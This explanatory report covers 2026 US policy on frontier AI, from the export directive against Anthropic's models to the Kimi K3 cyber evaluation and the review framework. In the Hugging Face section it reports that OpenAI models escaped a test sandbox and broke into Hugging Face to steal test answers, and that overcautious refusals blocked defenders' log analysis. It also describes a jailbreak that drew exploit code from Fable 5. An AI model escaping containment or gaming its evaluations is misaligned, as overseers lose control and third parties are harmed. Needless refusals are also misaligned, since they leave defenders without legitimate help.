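On 9 June Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong filters against hacking requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few Glasswing partners could use it.

Three days later Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter in which he ordered it not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to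 comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody.

The letter gave no details of the security concern, as Anthropic complained that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The cause seems to have been a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, writes that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

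The two sides disagree about what came next and how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that the company refused. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks described the jailbreak as making a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic described it as a request to read some code and fix its flaws, which is routine work for network defenders.

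Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that, in the company's own tests, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, even Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but the claim is specific enough for the government to refute if it is wrong, and the government has published no evidence against it. The tests covered only the flaws in Amazon's report, so they do not show what a more persistent attacker could have got out of Fable 5 with the same trick.

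If Anthropic is right about Kimi, the government shut down an American model over a capability that a Chinese model also had, and the directive did nothing about the Chinese one. Four House members from both parties raised this issue in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter to Lutnick dated 18 June. They asked whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same capability and whether the department had tested every model against the same standard.

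The department backed down in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for providing Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), said that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Some writers therefore count 18 days, until the controls ended, and others 19, until customers regained Fable 5.

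Anthropic made concessions to reach this outcome. It trained a new filter that blocks the technique from Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. It promised the government earlier access to its models and their safeguards, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and computing power for government tests. In a post quoted by Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick said that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The word "approve" is odd because an order issued four weeks earlier had disclaimed any preclearance requirement.

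Anthropic also proposed a common scale for jailbreak severity, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would consider how far a jailbreak takes the attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it unlocks, how much skill it needs and how easily people can find it. On the first measure, a jailbreak scores low if weaker, publicly available models could do the same job. The same jailbreak of an American model therefore becomes less serious by this measure as the models on Hugging Face improve, so a government assessing the risk from Fable 5 also has to test Kimi.

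### Is using a model an export?

The directive was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can use to tell a single company privately that it needs an export licence, without first writing a public rule. It was the first such letter to cover all foreigners worldwide. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that BIS has sent these letters fairly regularly to firms selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers.

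It cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows BIS to require a licence where goods might reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The government has an obvious reason to keep a strong hacking model from Russian military intelligence, but it is less clear how that justifies requiring a licence for civilians in Canada.

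The bigger difficulty is that customers abroad never receive the model's weights. They type a question, Anthropic's servers run the model, and an answer comes back. BIS had told companies in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and Mayer Brown points out that the opinions are still on BIS's website. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover it.

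One possible answer for the government is that the dangerous export is the model's output. Export law defines "technology" as information needed to develop or use controlled items, so working instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. Rozenshtein thinks this is arguable, but whether it could support a ban on all foreign use would depend on how badly the filters worked. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that the letter named the models and did not mention particular outputs.

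Another answer is that distillation makes access to a model amount to access to the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay counters this well by comparing distillation to reverse engineering. Engineers can often reconstruct something like a program's source code from the finished program, yet the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States cover source code and expressly exclude the finished program. If the possibility of reverse engineering doesn't make sharing an ordinary program a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a chatbot one.

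On balance, the legal case for controlling ordinary access looks weak, though Rozenshtein finds the framework at least plausible on its face. Anthropic complied the evening the directive was issued, so the controls were in effect for 18 days despite these legal doubts. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the directive exceeded the government's authority. The department lifted the controls a week later.

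### GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day Lutnick eased the restrictions on Mythos 5, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. It had shown the government what the models could do and, at officials' request, was releasing them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with them. Mayer Brown quotes the company as calling this a "short-term step" towards wider release in the following weeks, while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) also reports that officials asked OpenAI to limit the model to vetted partners. The restricted phase lasted two weeks.

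GPT-5.6's release followed the sequence in Executive Order 14409 quite closely, although the framework was not due until 1 August and nobody had published a threshold for deciding that the model was covered. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had celebrated the directive against Anthropic, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models, which gave grounds for the suspicion that the administration was simply punishing the company. But the request to OpenAI shows that officials' concern extended to at least one other company. The treatment was still hardly equal, since OpenAI received a request before its release and Anthropic received a licence requirement after its own.

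### A control that works in one direction

Export law covers what leaves the country or reaches foreigners. It gave the Commerce Department power over Fable 5 because an American company was serving the model to people abroad, but it gives the department no comparable power over a Chinese model entering the United States.

The export regulations mostly don't cover published weights. In the text reproduced by BIS, they apply to everything in the United States, all American-made items wherever they are, and some foreign products made with American technology, but they exclude published information and software. Under *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, unclassified technology or software counts as published once its owner has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website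 is one of the listed ways to do so.

Export law can treat two developers with equally capable models differently. One, in San Francisco, keeps its weights private and filters what users ask. The Commerce Department can send it a letter, and if the June directive was lawful, the company then needs permission to serve a customer in Toronto. The other, in Beijing, posts its weights on Hugging Face, and someone in Chicago downloads them. This is an import, so export law doesn't apply. Sending the file from Chicago to Toronto would be an export, but the rules exclude published software.

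The exclusion covers published models regardless of the developer's nationality, so it would protect OpenAI's gpt-oss as much as a model from DeepSeek. In practice it favours Chinese developers because they publish more of their best work. It also creates the wrong security incentive, since a closed model with filters is subject to a control that does not apply to a published model without them.

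A licence that forbids redistributing the weights might stop a model from counting as published. The department might also try to stop an American developer before it posts its weights, when the exclusion doesn't yet apply. Nobody seems to have tested either point.

The department could change the definition, which already has two exceptions. Some encryption software stays under control even after publication, as do files that let a machine produce a gun. The gun exception is a relevant precedent because anyone can download such a file and use it to make something dangerous. But a similar exception for model weights would mainly restrain American developers and websites, since Moonshot could keep publishing from China.

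The Biden administration chose not to write such an exception. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created the first export control on model weights, for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* describes the control as covering certain closed-weight models, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* quotes the clause that exempted any model already published. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, saying it would have stifled innovation.

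Cutting off foreign users can also push them towards models that Washington can't control. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the June shutdown showed allies how quickly they could lose access to an American model, and that this gives other countries a reason to rely on open-weight ones. Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. An 18-day interruption probably didn't change many countries' plans by itself, but cautious buyers have to allow for the possibility of another.

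### How voluntary is the review?

On paper, a developer can ignore the framework. The order imposes no penalty for staying out, and an executive order can't create new penalties without a law authorizing them. The Next Web also concluded that companies could opt out.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave a different impression at a House hearing in July. Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next frontier lab to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's pathway, according to S&P Global (2026). He came close to admitting that the export letter serves as the penalty the order lacks. The threat is credible even if the letter was unlawful, because a company can lose weeks of sales before a court rules.

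Companies also face softer pressures to take part. The law firm Ropes & Gray expects that voluntary schemes with wide participation will tend to become a standard that everyone must meet, and companies that want government contracts have a reason to cooperate anyway. The order itself is voluntary, but after June it would be misleading to call the whole arrangement voluntary for a large American developer with a model that is strong at hacking.

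Anthropic received the letter even though, by its own account, it had worked with the US government and others for weeks before the launch to test Fable 5's safeguards by attacking them. A developer deciding whether to take part could reasonably conclude that refusing is risky but that cooperating doesn't guarantee protection.

This pressure does not extend to Chinese developers. The order refers to "AI developers" without specifying nationality, so Z.ai could in principle volunteer a model for review. Ropes & Gray doubts that foreign developers would want to, since they would have to give an unreleased model to an American spy agency and their own governments might object. In August, Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reported that the finished framework leaves out open-weight models, which would make the question of foreign participation even more theoretical.

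### The argument over secrecy

Even critics of the process mostly accept that the government should test powerful models before release. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, objects to how little outsiders can know about the process. A developer can't tell in advance whether its model will be covered. Nobody has published how the government chose the roughly 100 organizations with early access, or how a company could appeal. The GPT-5.6 release also left it unclear when the 30 days begin and what happens when they end.

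De Mooy's best argument is a precedent from export control. For decades the government published the thresholds that triggered controls on encryption and computer hardware, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its assessment methods classified. It could do the same for AI models by naming the hacking abilities that trigger a review and keeping the test questions secret. A threshold based on training compute would be easier to publish but less effective, as De Mooy admits, because later training can make a model much more dangerous without using much computing power.

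The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns that because the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, nobody independent can catch a mistake. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The paper also recommends that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. These changes would take some time and money but reveal few secrets.

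Rasser goes further and calls for Congress to create a new review agency with emergency powers short of a total shutdown. People usually object that industry would capture such an agency. Rasser answers that the June episode already looked like capture, since one company's unverified report about another company's product led to a worldwide ban. Kessler disputes that description. At the July hearing he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that CAISI was the part of the department that did such assessments.

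That defence would be stronger if the evaluation were public, even in summary. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is not obvious what in CAISI's work supported the ban, though there may be a good reason that is classified.

Kessler also defended the speed of the process. BIS had not consulted the State, Defense and Energy departments as it does for licence applications, and he said it didn't have to for an "is informed" letter. He expected more rules on frontier releases but did not think that more regulation "equates to more national security". Speed is a fair consideration when a dangerous model is already in use, because a public rule can take months. But it is a better reason for sending a secret letter on a Friday evening than for leaving the terms of a permanent framework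 unpublished.

Keeping the benchmark secret has a more specific justification. Published test questions could show attackers which skills the government fears most, and developers could train their models to do badly on them. De Mooy accepts that some technical detail should stay classified, but wants the government to publish every year how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. The reasons for keeping the benchmark secret don't apply to these statistics.

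De Mooy also reports that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. CAISI's public report on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released the same month, suggests that any such instruction either did not cover Chinese models or didn't last. If it did not cover them, Americans can now read the government's findings on Chinese models but not on the American models they are more likely to use.

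## July and August 2026: Kimi K3 and the exemption for open-weight models

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July, which would let anyone copy the model. American officials had spent much of the previous month holding back the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI because of their hacking ability. Kimi K3 seemed to be in the same class, and the US government had no procedure for dealing with it.

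K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (weights), according to *Kimi K3*, the description published by its developer, Moonshot AI. DeepSeek V4 has 1.6 trillion, and Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable level territory* (2026) called K3 the largest open-weight model available. Axios reported that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding (building the part of a website that visitors see). On many other benchmarks it finished just behind those two, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Fable 5 had returned to customers and GPT-5.6 had opened to the public only that month, so the capability lag for ordinary coding work had shrunk to almost nothing.

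Moonshot published the weights on schedule. The files total 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told Froman (2026), in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, that K3 is too large for an ordinary laptop or desktop and needs advanced AI chips, which come almost entirely from American firms. But few people need to run it themselves. On the day the weights came out, Willison found seven hosts already offering K3 through OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $15 per million of output. The licence gives Moonshot some control over the bigger hosts by requiring a company that sells access to models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot once its group's revenue passes $20 million over twelve months.

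K3 mattered to security officials mainly as part of a trend of open-weight models closing the gap with closed ones. Just before K3's weights appeared, CAISI's UK counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI warned that defenders had only "a short window" before the best existing hacking abilities might become available without the same safeguards (quoted in Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*). Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, so if the gap AISI measured held, a downloadable model should match its hacking skills between October 2026 and January 2027.

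### The joint British and American evaluation

CAISI and AISI published their results on 23 July, a week after the announcement and four days before the weights came out. By comparison, CAISI took eight months to publish anything on DeepSeek-R1. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), updated on 12 August, describes two main tests.

The first, ExploitBench, comes from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 real security flaws found since 2023 in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack in stages. It first reaches the faulty code and makes it crash, then tries to read and change the program's memory, and then tries to take control of what the program does next. At the last stage, arbitrary code execution, the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine.

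K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model as of June. But K3 didn't reach the last stage on any of the 41 flaws, so its score reflects progress through the earlier stages only. The most capable models reached the last stage on an average of 20 flaws. A skilled attacker could still let K3 do the early work and take over where it gets stuck, but a novice would only be able to crash the browser.

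The second test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attacker has to complete 32 steps in order, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5.

K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Four closed models had done this before, and the best two succeeded six and seven times out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone tells it to and gives it a way into the network.

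K3's one success in ten attempts is weak evidence of how often it would succeed, since the result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. It does show that K3 can carry out the attack, which matters more for a model that anyone can download, because an attacker can keep trying. It is less clear how far the result applies to real companies, because the simulated network had no defenders or defensive software, and the designers had made sure that a route through it existed. Setting off alarms also did not count against K3, whereas the nine failed attempts might have alerted someone at a real company.

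K3's trained refusals did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations during the tests. The institutes give no refusal rate for K3, so it cannot be compared with GLM-5.2's.

The institutes ran only a small selection of tests because of the way K3 was hosted at the time. Their overall cyber score for K3 comes from ExploitBench alone, while the scores for other models draw on many more tasks, so K3's has a wider margin of error. McGuire takes the assessment to mean that K3 was about six months behind American models in cyber. That may be right, but the estimate is based on 41 flaws in one piece of software. K3's lead over GLM-5.2 on that test was eight percentage points, or about three flaws, though K3 also did better on the network test.

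The institutes tested the closed American models with their filters switched off to measure their full ability, but the public gets these models with the filters on. The scores therefore compare ability and could easily mislead anyone comparing safety. An American model that completes 20 of 41 browser attacks in a government laboratory may refuse to attempt any of them for an ordinary customer. K3 completes none, but its full ability is available to every customer. Nobody has published a test of how far an attacker of average skill would get with each model as sold, the comparison that would matter most for a decision about K3.

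### The Hugging Face intrusion

On the day Moonshot announced K3, the model-sharing site Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent used a malicious dataset to run its own code on a machine that processes datasets, then collected login credentials and spread through several internal groups of servers over a weekend.

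The company's AI-based monitoring software flagged the intrusion. Staff then wanted an AI model to help them analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried frontier models through commercial services, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and exploit code. DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. Staff used it to reconstruct the timeline, identify which credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. The work took hours instead of the usual days.

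David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, took this as proof that American safeguards were a mistake. He wrote that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones "handle without issue" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argued that defenders can't have tools that refuse to look at malicious code or get their accounts flagged during an incident.

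Delangue is right about that, and the problem may be widespread. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reported that SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, could not finish its cyber benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently. Such refusals hinder defenders more than attackers, because a law-abiding company usually sends requests under its own name through official services, while an attacker can use whichever model complies.

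But Sacks' conclusion goes well beyond what the case shows. Hugging Face needed a model that would read attack code and explain it. GLM-5.2 will also write attack code, and SaferAI found that it refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or potentially dangerous biology tasks it was set. A filter that allowed log analysis and blocked exploit writing would have served Hugging Face just as well. Such a filter is hard to build because both kinds of request contain the same dangerous-looking text, but that is a reason to improve filters or to check who is asking. Anthropic was already vetting users of Mythos 5. The drawback is that companies have to get approval before an attack begins, and most haven't.

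GLM-5.2 was also useful because Hugging Face ran the model itself, so the attack data and the credentials in the logs never left its systems. This benefit did not depend on weak safeguards. An American open-weight model would have given the same protection, but the strongest open-weight model for this kind of work was Chinese. Hugging Face advises others to choose and check, before an incident happens, a capable model that they can run themselves. Although its business depends on open models, the company added that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

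Five days later, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that its own models had carried out the intrusion during an internal evaluation. The models had found an unknown flaw in another company's software, escaped from a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test they were taking, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026). The defenders' best tool against these American models, which were running in an American data centre, was Chinese. Chatham House points out that a ban on Chinese models would not have stopped this attack. The new federal review would not have stopped it either, because the models escaped inside OpenAI's research network before OpenAI had anything to submit.

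The incident shows one real drawback of strict safeguards, but it can't show whether their benefits outweigh that drawback, because nobody knows how many attackers used GLM-5.2 that month or how many gave up on Claude.

### The July dispute

Some officials wanted to keep Chinese models away from American businesses. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling American models and using banned chips, and the administration weighed sanctions on Chinese labs, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported. In 2025 the administration had already considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Officials had also considered just issuing an advisory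 to discourage people from using the models.

McGuire made the case for a ban more fully than any official did in public. He argued that AI models increasingly write the world's software, so a company that uses a Chinese model to write code for cars or routers may be building in flaws it can't see. In Froman's interview, McGuire said there is evidence that Chinese models are more likely to insert vulnerabilities when they believe they are working for US government employees. Further training might remove the behaviour, but nobody can confirm this by inspecting the weights. McGuire would apply the ban to businesses and hosts, but not to individuals who download a model. He also insisted that the objection is to the models' Chinese origin, and that nobody in Washington was pushing to ban open-weight models as such.

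The industry was not reassured, and on 24 July a group of companies including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Palantir published an open letter defending open-weight models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI, which sell mostly closed models, joined over the weekend. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counted 235 signatories by 2 August. The signatories argued that closed models can also be breached or misused, that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure, and that outsiders can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards for it. They also defended distillation as a widely used and legitimate technique, a surprising position for OpenAI to endorse.

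Nearly 200 startups told the administration that they depended on Chinese open-weight models because they couldn't afford frontier ones. Suhail Doshi of the startup Particle predicted that a ban would mean "hundreds of companies that instantly die", according to a commentary published by CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations. Doshi has a lot to lose from a ban, but K3 does cost half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the same commentary.

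Sacks mainly objected to federal review of American models. The day after Moonshot announced K3, he wrote that America was "tying itself in knots" and that the rest of the world would not follow American rules. Axios read the post as a reply to Anthropic, which had proposed in June that the government should be able to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests, and paraphrased it as a warning against approval requirements that Beijing would never accept. Sacks made the same argument in August, when he said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans wait for driving licences. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) quotes him as writing that such an agency would create long queues for testing and handicap the United States against China, which would not adopt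 the same constraints.

Sacks is right that an American review doesn't slow Moonshot down, but it is less clear how much it would slow American developers. The June order allows the government up to 30 days with a model. If the American lead in cyber is about six months, a full 30-day delay would use up only a sixth of it. K3 had already caught up in front-end coding while American developers faced no mandatory review, so a review can't explain the loss of that lead. Anthropic's 18-day shutdown is a better example of the harm Sacks fears, but it came from an improvised order, and a predictable process might prevent another. Chinese developers also don't always publish as fast as they can. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety testing that August.

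Anthropic did not sign the industry letter. Amodei responded on 27 July with Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, in which he denied ever having advocated a ban. He wrote that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He argued that a rule against their use by American businesses would mostly protect American AI companies from competition and would do nothing about misuse, because the people planning cyberattacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

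This is a good objection to only part of McGuire's plan. A ban on business use wouldn't stop a criminal from attacking a hospital with K3, but it might stop the hospital's supplier from shipping software with hidden flaws, which is the danger McGuire has in mind.

Amodei proposes mandatory testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed and from any country, with an exemption for weaker models from startups and universities. The tests would cover cyber and biological risks and whether a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. He thinks open-weight models may carry more risk because developers can't monitor or withdraw them, but he wants testing to determine whether they do. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with K3 and would benefit commercially from the policy, which is a reason to scrutinize his argument. Most of the letter's signatories had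 interests too. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Microsoft hosts the models.

The underlying disagreement between the signatories and Anthropic is whether attackers or defenders gain more when everybody has a powerful model. The signatories believe defenders do, but Amodei doubts it. His strongest example is biology, where an attacker might quickly make a dangerous virus from widely available materials, while a defence takes years to develop and distribute. In software, a company can often patch a flaw within days of finding it. The Hugging Face case therefore supports the letter on cybersecurity but has no bearing on biology. The joint evaluation of K3 covered only cybersecurity, so it doesn't help with biology either.

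Amodei's plan would be hard to apply to Chinese developers such as Moonshot. CAISI and AISI tested K3 before its weights came out and found that its safeguards didn't prevent offensive work, but Moonshot still published the weights on the day it had promised. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work and that the Chinese Communist Party would need to agree to it. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible because it is in China's interest too. Until China agrees to testing, a mandatory test could stop an American developer from publishing a dangerous model but could only restrict how American companies use a Chinese one.

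### The 4 August briefing

On 4 August the White House held staff-level meetings with AI companies to go over the finished framework for reviewing frontier models. The June order had made hacking ability the test of whether a model was covered. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework added a requirement that the model be closed; it must also be state of the art and pose a risk to national security. The framework explicitly places no restrictions on open models after their release.

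The administration decided not to release the framework, and the White House declined to comment, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Reports of the exemption rely on unnamed people who attended the meetings or heard about them. Reporters at Axios, Bloomberg, POLITICO and The Wall Street Journal all got essentially the same account, which makes it fairly reliable. But only a handful of companies attended the meetings, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026), so the reporters may have shared some sources.

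Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, came closest to making an official statement on the exemption, though his remarks at a security conference in Las Vegas were only consistent with it and did not confirm it. He said the administration wanted to support American open-source AI and that a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" going through the approval process, according to *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times.

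The headlines differed over whose models were exempt. Bloomberg's story was about Chinese open-weight models, while *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article, was about American ones and named Nvidia as a developer that would benefit. The accounts are compatible, because if only closed models can be covered, every open-weight model is exempt, whether it comes from Nvidia or Moonshot. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports a general exemption for open-weight models.

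Ramkumar adds that the framework covers only closed models from the United States. If so, it would also exclude a Chinese developer that kept its weights private and sold access to Americans. K3 is exempt because its weights are open, but ending that exemption wouldn't necessarily bring K3 under the framework.

The exemption makes little practical difference for K3, because Moonshot had little reason to volunteer anyway. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios. He described restrictions on Chinese models as a separate fight over access and government purchasing.

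The exemption matters more for American developers of open-weight models, because the government can talk to Nvidia or OpenAI before they publish, which is the only time a review of an open model can help. A developer can still fix a closed model after release, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but can't fix the copies of an open model that people have downloaded. Judged by what can be fixed later, the framework exempts the models that most need review before release.

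No official has publicly defended the exemption, but there is a case for it. Open-weight models have so far trailed the best closed ones, so testing the closed ones gives the government several months' notice of what open models will be able to do. Reviewing every open model would then add delay but little information. This argument would fail if an American company released the weights of a frontier model. The government also has some information about American open models, because companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft have separate testing agreements with CAISI.

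Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden White House adviser, thought the framework could help Chinese open-source companies. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the administration seemed more afraid of a few closed American companies dominating AI than of Chinese competition. TechCentral.ie reported that Martijn Rasser wrote that a voluntary framework that covers only closed models "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies. Those companies are probably OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Ramkumar's sources thought that Meta and SpaceX, which now owns xAI's models, might not have to take part.

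Some open-weight developers saw the exemption as a disadvantage. They told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". A bank, for example, might well treat a completed federal review as a reason to buy. The developers also didn't know whether they could submit a model voluntarily. But companies that go through the review must keep the model in a high-security environment during the 30 days, log everyone who uses it and limit their own employees' access. In light of the Hugging Face intrusion, those rules might prove more useful than the review itself, because they apply while the model is still inside the company.

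### Whether the exemption has changed

At the August meetings, administration officials told companies that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, according to people familiar with the discussions who spoke to Mitchell (2026) for the Daily Signal article *SCOOP*. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a Chinese state news report that draws on The Wall Street Journal, says that open-weight models that are exempt at first might face review later if their capabilities jump. McGuire had predicted a few days before the meetings that within a year open models would be subject to the same pre-release safety rules as closed ones.

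Lutnick was also reportedly considering ways to encourage American labs to publish their weights, according to CEPA. Publishing them would reduce the dependence on Chinese models that Hugging Face and the startups had described, and increase the number of American models outside the review.

By early December 2026 the administration had announced no extension. An unannounced one would be hard for outsiders to detect, because the framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, had filed a freedom-of-information request for the framework in August, arguing that final agency decisions of this kind are public records.

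On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed an accord under which the companies promised internal controls and outside audits. The accord is voluntary and applies only to companies that take part, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so it did not bind Moonshot. Five days later Trump announced a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. The task force has 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), so its report is due in early February 2027.

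## July to October 2026: the laws that can restrict a foreign model

Some officials wanted to restrict Chinese models well before the federal review exempted open weights. In summer 2025 the Commerce Department drafted rules to protect American supply chains from Chinese open-source models, according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, which summarizes Axios's reporting. Advisers who favoured lighter regulation blocked the drafts. Kimi K3's release and a change of personnel in the White House then helped the supporters of restrictions regain influence.

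In summer 2026, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Bessent and Commerce Secretary Lutnick debated sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers of open models, according to New York Times reporting summarized in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. After technology companies protested, the administration set these ideas aside and turned to making American models more competitive. People in the industry expected no hard measures before Chinese President Xi Jinping's planned visit in September.

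Someone close to the government told Axios that the real policy was "slower and more durable" than a ban. It consisted of purchasing rules, threats of sanctions and public pressure on American companies that use Chinese models. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, had predicted something similar. He wrote that officials need only "create enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off". A bank that reads a vague warning may drop a Chinese model without anyone having to prove it is dangerous, and a warning is much harder to challenge in court than a rule. Ball also cautioned that if the big cloud companies stopped serving Chinese models, startups would turn to less careful hosts.

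Congress has passed no law on private use of foreign AI models, so officials would have to base any binding restriction on powers that Congress created for other purposes.

| Power | What officials must show | What it can reach | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal supply-chain orders | A supply-chain risk to federal systems | Agencies and their contractors, including products built on a foreign model | Private use outside federal work |
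| Entity List | Specific facts suggesting that a company acts against US security or foreign policy | Exports to the developer, such as chips | Anything Americans receive from the developer |
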